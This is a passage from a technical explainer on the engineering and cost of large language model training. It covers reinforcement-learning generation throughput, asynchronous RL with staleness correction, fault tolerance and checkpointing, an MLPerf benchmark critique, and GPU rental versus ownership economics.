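3. The machine runs forward and backward passes over the answers and updates the weights, so that better answers become more likely and worse ones less likely.

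In GRPO, a common method, an answer's influence depends on how far its score is from the average for the same problem. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every answer counts for zero, and the model learns nothing from text that took hours of GPU time to generate.

Reinforcement learning steps are large. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 4,096 answers per step, using texts of up to 65,536 tokens.

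### Why generation is slow

Training can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, but generation produces them one at a time, and the GPUs have to read all the weights from HBM again for each new token. If they generate B answers in parallel, the arithmetic intensity is about B FLOP per byte, while a GB200 needs about 312 FLOP per byte to be compute-bound.

Attention adds to the data read from memory, because each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens in its answer. In the example model these take 0.5 MB per token, or 8.3 GB for an answer that has reached 16,000 tokens. The table assumes that eight GB200s share one copy of the model and read HBM at full speed, and it leaves out communication between them.

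| Answers in progress | Data read per new token of each answer | Time | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,339 GB | 20.9 ms | 383 |
| 8 | 876 GB | 13.7 ms | 73 |
| 1 | 818 GB | 12.8 ms | 10 |

Training processes about 410 tokens per second per GPU at 40% MFU. Generation needs 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training, but it takes slightly more GPU time than training even with 64 answers in progress. With eight answers, it takes almost six times as much. The eight GPUs can fit at most about 80 answers of this length in memory alongside the weights, far fewer than 312.

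A smaller model shows the same pattern. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found in *PipelineRL* that the throughput of a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of answers, up to 128.

### One pool of chips and the long tail

The simplest layout uses every GPU for generation, then every GPU for training. Each answer comes from the current weights, and new weights hardly have to be moved because they are already on the machines that will generate the next answers. But training can't start until the last answer is finished, and a few answers take far longer than the rest.

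*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a database task with eight H200s. The model finished 99% of its answers within 36 seconds, but the slowest took 157 seconds. GPUs with no answers left sit idle, and the others have fewer and fewer answers in progress, which moves them down the table above. Across two tasks and several machines, these two losses accounted for 17–40% of all GPU-hours. Adding GPUs makes the problem worse, because each one starts with fewer answers and the longest answer takes about as long as before.

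Longer answers can increase the losses. In traces from *BatchGen* (2026), the last eight or fewer answers, each over 40,000 tokens long, took 30–80% of generation time.

Jacob and colleagues' system recovers part of the lost time without using old weights. It moves the unfinished answers onto fewer GPUs, and the freed GPUs start training on the finished answers. Only the weight update waits for the last answer. This made training up to 1.36 times as fast.

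### Separate generators and trainers

The other layout, called asynchronous RL, runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The generators start a new answer whenever one finishes, so the number in progress stays high. The trainers update the weights as soon as they have a full batch. As a result, some answers come from weights that are several updates old.

With in-flight updates, the generators pause partway through an answer, load the new weights and continue from the same token, so one answer may come from several versions of the model. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) discards the stored keys and values at each update and recalculates them with the new weights.

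| System | Model size | GPUs | Share generating | Speed-up | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 1.5 billion | 128 H800s | 75% | 2.3 times | verl, a synchronous system |
| AReaL | 32 billion | 384 H800s | 75% | 1.5 times | verl |
| PipelineRL | 7 billion | 128 H100s | 38% | About 2 times | Conventional RL, with estimated throughput |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion (MoE) | 480 H200s | 73% | More than 2 times | The same system without in-flight updates |

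The 2.77-fold speedup that Fu and colleagues highlight is relative to a synchronous version of AReaL, which was slower than verl. The speedup over verl is more useful, and it was smaller for the larger model. AReaL reached about the same benchmark scores in less time.

The best way to divide GPUs between generators and trainers depends on how long the answers are and how efficiently each side runs, so a team should measure both first.

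### Correcting for old answers

Answers generated with old weights contain too many of the tokens that those weights made more likely than the current ones do. The usual correction is to multiply each token's contribution by an importance ratio, which is its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old weights. If the old weights gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current ones give it 0.3, the ratio is 1.5.

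A few tokens can have very large ratios and dominate the update. Piché and colleagues cap the ratio at 5, while Senghaas and colleagues ignore tokens whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5. Even fresh answers need some correction, because generation and training software can calculate noticeably different probabilities from identical weights. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this mismatch can crash a run after several days.

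AReaL also had to modify PPO, the method from which GRPO derives. PPO limits how far an update can move the model from the weights that generated the answers. When the answers are old, this limit keeps the model close to an outdated version. Fu and colleagues instead measure the limit from the weights at the start of the current training step, and use a separate ratio to correct for the age of the answers.

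They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows its scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 250 training steps.

| Maximum age of answers, in steps | Standard PPO | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With the correction, answers up to eight steps old did little harm. Each figure comes from a single run, and the standard method did worse at four steps than at eight, so small differences in the table mean little. INTELLECT-3 also discards answers that span more than eight versions of the weights. That shows the limit can work on a much larger model, but there was no synchronous run to show whether it made the results worse.

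Eight steps is not a safe limit for every run. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that training Llama models became unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps between weight copies exceeded a roughly fixed value, so doubling the interval would require halving the learning rate. Some unstable runs collapsed only late, so a short test can miss the problem. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that discarding the oldest answers may also remove more of the hard problems, because long answers age more while the model writes them.

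### Weight copies instead of gradients

With separate pools, the main new traffic is copies of the weights, which are 810 GB each in the example. If three quarters of the 8,192 GPUs generate answers in groups of eight, the machine needs 768 copies. Each GPU receives 101 GB, which takes about a second at 100 GB/s. Software can make this much slower. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists reported times from roughly one second to 740 seconds for models of about a terabyte.

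Sending a copy of the weights between sites takes as long as sending the gradients in pretraining, which is 22 minutes over a 5 Gbit/s link. But reinforcement learning needs the transfer less often, since an INTELLECT-3 step took about 25 minutes, while pretraining without a method such as DiLoCo needs an exchange at every 4.75-second step. The generators can also keep writing answers with the old weights while the new ones arrive. A remote site needs only one copy over the long link and can distribute it locally. It sends back little data, since 4,096 answers of 16,000 tokens each take up about 0.3 GB.

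The copies also compress extremely well. RL uses very low learning rates, so most updates are too small to change a weight once the software rounds it to BF16, though they still add up in the trainer's FP32 weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of BF16 weights stay exactly the same from one step to the next.

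Sending only the changed values cut a 14 GB copy to 140 MB without losing data. A similar method from Hu and colleagues made copies 60 to 101 times smaller for models of 8 to 671 billion parameters. At those rates, the example's 810 GB would shrink to 8–14 GB and take 13–22 seconds to send over the 5 Gbit/s link. The same approach doesn't work for gradients, because about 99% of them are not zero.

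### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used this tolerance for slow links to train a 32-billion-parameter model with volunteers' GPUs around the world (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). A trusted cluster updated the weights, while the volunteers' GPUs handled generation. Relay servers passed on the new weights in pieces, so volunteers could start downloading before the relays had the whole file.

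| Stage, in the run with longer answers | Time |
|---|---|
| Sending 62 GB of weights to all volunteers | 14 minutes |
| Collecting enough checked answers for a batch | 29 minutes |
| Training on a batch | 21 minutes |

The first two stages together last about as long as two training steps. The trainers therefore used answers generated with weights at least two steps old and were rarely idle. In earlier tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four steps had given the same rewards as synchronous training.

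Volunteers might use a model that needed less compute or cut answers short, so their software stored a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations every 32 tokens. A trusted machine recalculated the activations for a sample of answers and compared them with the fingerprints. It could process all the tokens of an answer at once, so checking an answer was up to 100 times as fast as generating it.

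Generation used about four times as much computation as training, partly because the system discarded problems whose answers all received the same score. The trained model scored slightly higher than the starting model on AIME 2024 (78.8, up from 76.6) and on a coding test (67.8, up from 66.1), but lower on a test of following instructions (81.5, down from 83.4). The starting model had already undergone a lot of RL, so INTELLECT-2 is stronger evidence that the system works than that it produces a much better model.

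### CPUs for tools

When a model learns to write software or use a browser, each answer needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model's commands run on a CPU. INTELLECT-3 used more than 4,000 sandboxes at once for its coding problems. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 11,858 sandboxes at Amazon.

There seems to be no standard number of CPU cores per GPU. The test machine in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) had 23 per GPU, though the experiments let the sandboxes use only four of those, and the one in *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) had 24. A GB200 system has 36 per GPU, but those cores also have to launch work on the GPUs.

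A planner can estimate how many CPU cores are needed from the number of sandboxes and how busy they are. INTELLECT-3's 4,000 sandboxes come to about eight per GPU. If each sandbox uses one core for a quarter of the time, two cores per GPU are enough. If each constantly runs tests on four cores, 33 cores per GPU are needed. Most sandboxes are idle while the model generates text, so Senghaas and colleagues aim to put 256 on each server and let them share its cores.

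If there are too few CPU cores, commands queue and the GPUs run short of answers to continue. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes keeping many answers in progress, so that some generate while others wait for their tools. This keeps the GPUs busy during short delays, but the keys and values of the waiting answers may still take up GPU memory. Overloaded cores can also damage the training data, because a correct program may fail its tests when they time out.

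More cores don't always help. Senghaas and colleagues ran thousands of sandboxes through the standard interface of Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers. This overloaded the central management software, so each command took up to 2.5 seconds. An answer that used all 200 permitted turns, with one command each, could be delayed by more than eight minutes. They fixed this by sending commands directly to the sandboxes.

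### Reinforcement learning's share of training compute

The share going to reinforcement learning (RL) has risen quickly from a low level. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on RL was "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. SemiAnalysis still called it "generally small" that June. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attributed major gains in capability to growing RL compute.

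In the clearest recent example, Cursor disclosed that RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). There seems to be no comparable public figure for the largest general models, so it is unclear how typical this is.

RL also takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes an MFU of 5–20% for RL and 15–35% for pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that divided its FLOP equally between the two would spend two thirds of its GPU-hours on RL.

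## Keeping the run going and measuring its throughput

The example run takes 54 days only if nothing breaks. With 8,192 GPUs, something will probably break several times a day, and in a synchronous run one failed GPU stops all the others.

### Time between failures

If chips fail independently and at a steady rate, the calculation is simple:

time between failures = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

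If each GPU, including its share of the server and cables, failed once a year on average, the 8,192 GPUs would have a failure every 1.07 hours (the 8,760 hours in a year divided by 8,192), or about 1,200 during the run. The same calculation applies to other parts, such as network links. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster would have its first link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average.

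One failure per GPU per year is pessimistic. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is one every 3.1 hours, or one per GPU every 5.8 years. At that rate, the example machine would stop every 6.2 hours, about 210 times in all. GB200 racks are much denser than H100 servers and may be less reliable, so planning for a failure rate between the two is safer.

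### How often to save a checkpoint

After a failure, the run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Frequent saves take up time, while rare ones mean more steps to repeat. If each save stops the run for C seconds, the saves are T seconds apart and failures come every M seconds on average, the share of time lost is about

C/T + T/(2M)

The second term assumes that a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the formula that John Young published in 1974 and John Daly later refined:

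T = √(2CM)

| Pause for each save | Time between failures | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 1.07 hours | 8 minutes | 12.5% |
| 30 s | 6.2 hours | 19 minutes | 5.2% |
| 0.04 s | 1.07 hours | 18 seconds | 0.5% |

The 30-second pause assumes that the GPUs wait while the example's 4.9 TB is written to storage at about 160 GB/s. The last row is closer to current practice. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a checkpoint at every step and slows training by less than 0.9%, which would be about 0.04 seconds per step in the example. The system keeps backups on other servers in the cluster, chosen so that a single fault is unlikely to destroy both a checkpoint and its backup.

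The formula leaves out restart time. If a restart takes 10 minutes and failures come every 64 minutes, restarts take up 16% of the time, however often the run saves. Once saving takes little time, a team gains more from faster restarts than from a better save interval.

### What interrupted real runs

Meta's engineers attributed about 78% of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Faulty GPUs caused 148, HBM 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest.

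Later runs did better, at least up to about 32,000 GPUs.

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | – | 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, estimate for a larger machine | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |

The last two rows come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). The 2.6 hours is calculated from the paper's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, assuming eight GPUs per server. Each GPU was therefore about 40% less likely to interrupt training than in the Llama 3 run. Faulty GPU arithmetic caused 7% of interruptions, down from 35%, partly because Meta now removes misbehaving GPUs quickly. HBM had become the most common cause, at 23%.

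The 44% estimate assumes a 10-minute restart every 18 minutes. At the 32,000-GPU job's failure rate per server, a 100,000-GPU job would fail only every 50 minutes, and the same restarts would leave 80% of the time for training. The larger machine spans several buildings and has a more complicated network, so its failure rate per server may be almost three times as high. A planner with a similar machine should measure its failure rate before accepting the 44%.

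People also stop runs on purpose. Over three months at ByteDance, 17% of incidents were manual restarts to change code or data. Wan and colleagues save time by holding non-urgent changes until the next failure, when the run has to restart anyway.

### Faster restarts and spare servers

Salpekar and colleagues timed the parts of a restart at different scales:

- Finding a replacement server took up to five minutes when the job returned all its GPUs to Meta's cloud and requested them again. Keeping spare servers ready removed most of this delay.
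- Opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
- Starting the software, loading the checkpoint and checking the servers took about as long at every scale.
- The first training step took several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one, because the software had to compile code and prepare data.

The example machine already has spares, because each copy of the model uses 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs, which leaves two trays of four GPUs each. If a GPU fails, a spare tray in the same rack can replace its tray, and the tensor and pipeline traffic stays on NVLink. A replacement server elsewhere in the building would have to send that traffic over the much slower scale-out network.

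When quick tests fail to find the broken machine, ByteDance's system also saves time by replacing the whole group of suspect machines with spares and restarting, rather than looking for the exact fault. This leaves some healthy servers unused for a while, but it keeps thousands of other GPUs from sitting idle during a diagnosis.

### Continuing without the broken part

In an elastic run, the remaining GPUs continue training after a failure. Salpekar and colleagues divide Meta's machine into replicas of thousands of GPUs, each with a complete copy of the training state. When a GPU fails, its replica recovers as follows:

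1. The replica leaves the run, and the others continue with a smaller batch.
2. The software replaces the broken server and restarts the replica.
3. While the other replicas compute a step, the restarted one copies the current weights and optimiser state from their GPUs.
4. At the end of the step, it adds a gradient of zero to the all-reduce. It receives the same sum as the others and makes the same update, so its weights now match theirs.

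On 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay per failure from 10 minutes to 3, which raised the estimated effective training time from 44% to 80%. The changing batch size didn't significantly harm the model, though this is extrapolated from tests on 256 GPUs. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo goes further by letting groups of chips train at different speeds, but its high goodput was only shown in simulation.

The example run can't simply drop one of its 128 copies, because ZeRO stage 1 divides a single set of optimiser state among all of them. The planners could instead form 16 groups of eight copies and give each group a full set. This would raise the optimiser state on each GPU from 0.6 GB to 9.5 GB, which still fits in memory. A failure would then remove 512 GPUs, or 6% of the machine, until the group recovered.

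### What faults look like in the logs

| Fault | Sign in the logs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | An error message or exit code, usually within a minute | Replace the server and restart |
| Hang | No new steps and no error until a timeout | Find the GPU that the others are waiting for |
| Straggler | Longer steps, but a normal loss for the tokens processed | Find the GPU that joins collectives last |
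| Silent data corruption | An invalid loss, or a sudden jump in the loss or a few weights, at normal speed | Return to an earlier checkpoint and test suspect servers |

Crashes are the easiest failures to diagnose. NVIDIA's driver records many hardware faults as numbered XID codes, including lost GPUs, memory errors and broken NVLink connections. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) used these codes to study failures on a 504-GPU cluster. Other faults need separate monitoring.

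A hang may leave no message. *Mycroft* (2025) describes a reduce-scatter that gets stuck while the GPUs sit idle. NCCL may wait 30 or 60 minutes before reporting an error, and in this example half an hour would waste about 4,100 GPU-hours. Meta's monitoring tool collects data from all GPUs every 5–20 seconds and traces which ones are waiting for which. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time, though each job used only hundreds of GPUs.

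A straggler is usually the GPU that spends the least time in collectives. If an all-reduce takes 0.25 seconds and one GPU arrives 0.75 seconds late, the others record one second in the collective because they had to wait, while the late GPU records only 0.25 seconds. ByteDance now runs a monitoring system, SMon, based on the analysis in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*.

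Slowdowns can also come from the network or the weather. According to *MCCL*, slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, or about 900 steps in the example. Llama 3's throughput varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat slowed the GPUs, so a small dip every afternoon doesn't necessarily mean a part is failing.

### Silent data corruption

In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. The next all-reduce adds the bad gradient to the gradients from the other chips. Every copy of the model then gets the same wrong update, so comparing the copies afterwards doesn't reveal which chip caused the error.

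*LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six such interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3's training and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, so a few bad machines can cause most of these interruptions. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

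To find bad servers, Meta runs the same training steps with the same data on each suspected server and compares the resulting checkpoints. Some fast GPU routines add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so engineers first have to turn these routines off. Any difference between the checkpoints then points to a faulty chip.

Teams should also keep some older checkpoints. If the example's engineers noticed corruption a day late, they would lose nearly 200,000 GPU-hours of work. They would lose much more if every saved checkpoint already contained the bad update.

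### Four measures of speed

Tokens per second and MFU describe the machine's speed while it runs, and goodput accounts for the time lost to interruptions. Effective training time, as Meta and ByteDance use the term, is nearly the same as goodput. Time to a target loss combines the effects of speed, interruptions and the amount of training data needed:

time to target = tokens needed ÷ (tokens per second × goodput)

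The table applies this to the example, with an assumed goodput of 95% in most rows. All runs use 8,192 GPUs and reach the same loss.

| Change | Million tokens per second | MFU | Goodput | Tokens needed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 40% | 95% | 15.6 trillion | 56 |
| A straggler makes every step 10% longer | 3.1 | 36% | 95% | 15.6 trillion | 62 |
| Software that is 3% faster but crashes more | 3.5 | 41% | 88% | 15.6 trillion | 59 |
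| Batch of 64 million tokens | 4.4 | 53% | 95% | 21.1 trillion | 58 |
| NVFP4 arithmetic | 4.8 | 14% of the 4-bit peak | 95% | 21.2 trillion | 53 |

The straggler delays the run by almost six days but doesn't change goodput, because slow steps still count toward it. The faster software improves throughput and MFU, but the run finishes three days later. The larger batch keeps the pipeline fuller, which raises throughput by 31%, but the run needs 35% more tokens. The NVFP4 run has a very low MFU but would finish first if the estimate of 36% more tokens holds for a model this large.

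Throughput and MFU are useful for finding problems during a run because engineers can read them after every step. To compare batch sizes, number formats or optimisers, engineers need to measure how long training takes to reach a target loss.

### How MLPerf keeps the comparison fair

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains that MLPerf entrants run each benchmark several times, drop the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. The averages for language models still vary by roughly 5% either way, so a 3% lead is weak evidence that one system is faster. If a run needs less data than the reference run with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the run's time to remove the advantage.

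Everyone in the closed division trains the same model, so its results are better for comparing hardware. Entrants can still tune some settings. On the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark, for example, MLCommons lets them choose the batch size, learning rate and warm-up length, but the model must learn at a rate consistent with reference runs. The open division, where HPE entered its single-rack runs, also allows a different model or training method.

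Version 6.0, from June 2026, added a DeepSeek-V3 benchmark. MLCommons' *Motivation and Architectural Relevance* (2026) sets a target loss of 3.6 and a minimum batch of 15,360 texts of 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens. The model starts from an already trained checkpoint because otherwise the router would send very uneven numbers of tokens to the experts for about half the benchmark. This makes the results more representative of most of a long run, but it leaves out a difficult early phase of real runs.

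### CoreWeave's scaling result

CoreWeave's times for this model on GB300s, from MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, show how efficiency fell as the machine grew.

| GPUs | Minutes | Speedup from doubling | Efficiency of doubling | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | – | – | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 1.79 times | 90% | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 1.53 times | 76% | 276 |

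Across both doublings, the efficiency was 69%. Even if the first and last times were each off by 5% in ways that made CoreWeave look worse, it would be only 76%. CoreWeave told customers in its announcement that they can train faster without diminishing returns from communication or infrastructure limits. The first doubling roughly fits the company's description of near-linear scaling, but the second doesn't.

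Cisco reports 76–80% efficiency when doubling the number of GPUs for smaller language models. For Llama 3.1 405B in the 2025 round, IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports 90% of ideal scaling over a 16-fold increase, from 512 to 8,192 GPUs. That model is dense, so it needs no all-to-alls between experts.

CoreWeave's loss could come from lower throughput per GPU or from larger batches that need more data. The logs MLPerf publishes with its results could settle the question, through the number of texts each run needed to reach the target. The benchmark's design suggests that throughput is the main cause, because MLCommons aims for batches of about 15,000 to 18,000 texts. Suppose CoreWeave used the minimum batch on the smallest machine and 18,000 on the largest, and the extra texts in each batch did not help the model learn. The largest run would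 then need 17% more data, and its throughput efficiency would still be only 80%. If the batch size stayed the same, lower throughput would account for the whole loss.

Throughput per GPU can fall even when the network is fast. With a batch of 15,360 texts, each GPU's share falls from 7.5 texts on the smallest machine to fewer than two on the largest. In a simple four-stage pipeline that processes one text at a time, the share of time GPUs sit idle would rise from 9% to 29%, which would reduce efficiency to 79% of the smallest machine's even with an instant network. CoreWeave may have used a better schedule, but any run that adds GPUs while keeping its batch nearly fixed leaves each GPU less work to overlap with delays.

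The largest machine used 46% more GPU-hours for the same training. That may be worthwhile when the result is needed quickly, but it makes a small test a poor basis for predicting how many GPU-hours a larger run will need.

### What two minutes can't show

CoreWeave completed a DeepSeek-V3 training benchmark in 2.02 minutes, using 276 GPU-hours. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for the model's actual pretraining, on slower H800s. One version of CoreWeave's announcement is titled "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes", while another adds the word "Benchmark".

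NVIDIA reports a throughput of 6,338 tokens per second per GB300 on this model. At that speed, 8,192 GPUs would process at most 6.3 billion tokens in 2.02 minutes, about 0.04% of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion. Full training would take at least 3.3 days. This is very fast, but NVIDIA overstates it by promising in its post to cut training from months to minutes or hours.

A buyer also learns almost nothing about reliability from a short run. If the machine failed every 1.07 hours on average, a two-minute run would have only about a 3% chance of being interrupted, and the entrant could repeat it if it was. CoreWeave checked firmware, clock speeds and network links before starting, which is good practice but doesn't show how the machine behaves after weeks of heat and wear. The benchmark also ends too soon to show whether small errors from 8-bit arithmetic build up over trillions of tokens.

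NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* makes the same distinction. It presents MLPerf as evidence of performance and describes NVIDIA's resilience tools separately. A buyer planning a long run should therefore ask the supplier for records from a job that ran for several weeks, including interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, restart times and goodput.

### Who took part

MLCommons (2026) lists 24 organisations and 95 different systems in version 6.0. The organisations include NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Azure, Oracle and CoreWeave. Amazon, Meta, Intel and Huawei are missing, as are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, so labs that run many of the largest training jobs contributed no results of their own.

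Google's entry in MLPerf v6.0 describes NVLink and RoCE, so Google used NVIDIA GPUs rather than its own TPUs. AMD's chips appeared mostly in single servers, and the largest AMD system in the round trained an image generator on 512 GPUs. The results are therefore useful for comparing suppliers of NVIDIA machines, but they can't help a planner choose between GPUs and TPUs for a run on thousands of chips.

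## Paying for the run

A training run's bill depends on how many chip-hours it uses and what each one costs. The number of chip-hours follows from the amount of work, the chip's speed, and the time lost to inefficiency and interruptions:

cost = FLOP needed ÷ (peak FLOP/s × MFU × goodput × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Without interruptions, the example run needs 10.5 million GPU-hours, and at a goodput of 95% it needs 11.1 million. The planners probably also have to pay for all 72 GPUs in each rack, although the run uses only 64, which would bring the total to 12.5 million GPU-hours.

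### The bill at current prices

Few published prices cover the GB200. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed it from $6.22 an hour in September 2026, while CCIR's *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) put it at $13.52 in April for the best-equipped clusters. More data is available on the B200, a GPU of the same Blackwell generation that usually comes in eight-GPU servers. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives its early December price as $6.62 on SemiAnalysis' index and $8.92 on the index from Ornn, another price-data company. SpaceX, which rents out part of its GPU fleet, now charges $10–12 for small Blackwell clusters (钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*).

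| Price | Per GPU-hour | 10.5 million GPU-hours | 12.5 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, GPUTable | $6.22 | $65 million | $78 million |
| B200, SemiAnalysis index | $6.62 | $70 million | $83 million |
| B200, Ornn index | $8.92 | $94 million | $112 million |
| Blackwell, SpaceX | $10–12 | $105–126 million | $125–150 million |
| GB200, CCIR top tier | $13.52 | $142 million | $169 million |

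From here on, the example uses a price of $8, which is between the two B200 readings. The next table shows how the cost of the run depends on MFU at that price, assuming 95% goodput and no charge for unused GPUs.

| MFU | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14.8 million | $118 million |
| 40% | 11.1 million | $89 million |
| 50% | 8.9 million | $71 million |

Raising MFU from 40% to 50% saves $18 million, while letting it fall to 30% adds $30 million. Just going from 40% to 41% saves about $2 million, so a few months of software work can easily pay for itself. Raising goodput by one point saves about $0.9 million.

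### Renting for hours, months or years

With on-demand rental, a customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so in a shortage they run out of machines before they raise prices. That happened in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Even 64 H100s were hard to find, and customers competed to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on the spot market, where the provider can take the machine back. A team can't count on finding 8,192 connected GPUs on demand.

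By value, most rentals are contracts lasting several months or years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists what customers pay per megawatt of data-centre capacity. SemiAnalysis equates 50 MW with about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt, so these prices can be roughly converted to hourly prices per GPU.

| Commitment | Contract | Million dollars per MW per year | Dollars per GPU-hour |
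|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave | About 40 | 9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google, HSBC's estimate | 22–50 | 5.20–11.90 |
| 3 years | IREN | Over 20 | Over 4.80 |
| 5 years | IREN with NVIDIA | 18.2–18.7 | 4.30–4.40 |
| 5 years | Nscale's average | 13.45 | 3.20 |
| 5 years | IREN with Microsoft | 9.7 | 2.30 |

The contracts cover different chips and services, and megawatts aren't measured the same way in all of them, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A customer who commits for five years pays a quarter to a half of the short-term price. In return, the provider gets steady income it can borrow against, and the customer takes on the risk that rents will fall.

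The minimum length of a contract also affects the price of a single run. The example's 128 racks would cost about $119 million for 56 days at $9.50 an hour, but $192 million for a full three months. The team would then have five weeks left for tests or reinforcement learning. At Nscale's average price, a five-year contract for the same racks would commit the team to $1.3 billion. That would be cheaper than renting at $9.50 an hour only if the team used them at least 34% of the time.

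### What an owner pays per hour

Hardware is the owner's largest cost. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* gives a median asking price of $544,280 for a server with eight B300s, or about $68,000 per GPU. Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW machine implies about $24,000 per GPU for buildings and 2.7 kW of power per GPU, including cooling.

The other figures in the table are assumptions. They are $8,000 per GPU for the network, electricity at 8 cents per kWh, and yearly upkeep of 4% of the hardware's price. The servers and network last five years, the building lasts 15, and the owner borrows the whole amount at 7%.

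| Item | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| Server, including the GPU | 1.55 |
| Network | 0.18 |
| Building | 0.19 |
| Interest | 0.50 |
| Power | 0.22 |
| Staff and repairs | 0.35 |
| Total | 2.99 |

The first three rows are depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years of use. The purchase prices add up to $100,000 per GPU. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, told an audience in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. At 480 GPUs per megawatt, that is $104,000 per GPU, which is close to the total here.

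Nearly all of these costs continue when the machine is idle. Owning therefore wins when

share of hours in use > owner's hourly cost ÷ rental price

Owning at $2.99 breaks even with renting at $8 if the machine is in use 37% of the time, or for about 12 runs like the example over five years. A team with only one such run would use its machine 3% of the time and should rent. Under a five-year contract, the tenant pays for idle hours just as an owner does. Those contracts range from $2.30 to $4.40, which includes the $2.99 price of owning, so the choice between them depends mostly on the cost of borrowing and on what the chips will be worth later.

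*The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) describes two companies that sell access to the same NVIDIA chips, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. In the example, a rate of 15% would raise the owner's cost to $3.63 and the break-even point to 45%. Most of CoreWeave's debt carries the lower rate because it is backed by contracts with creditworthy customers, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15–16%. A cloud company that can borrow at a low rate can therefore make a profit renting out a machine for less than a start-up would spend to own one.

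### Who can train a large model

For a long time, training a large model required access to an existing machine. Google trained its DistBelief networks on its own servers, and academic groups applied for time on public supercomputers. In 2022, the BigScience collaboration trained the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on 384 A100 GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay.

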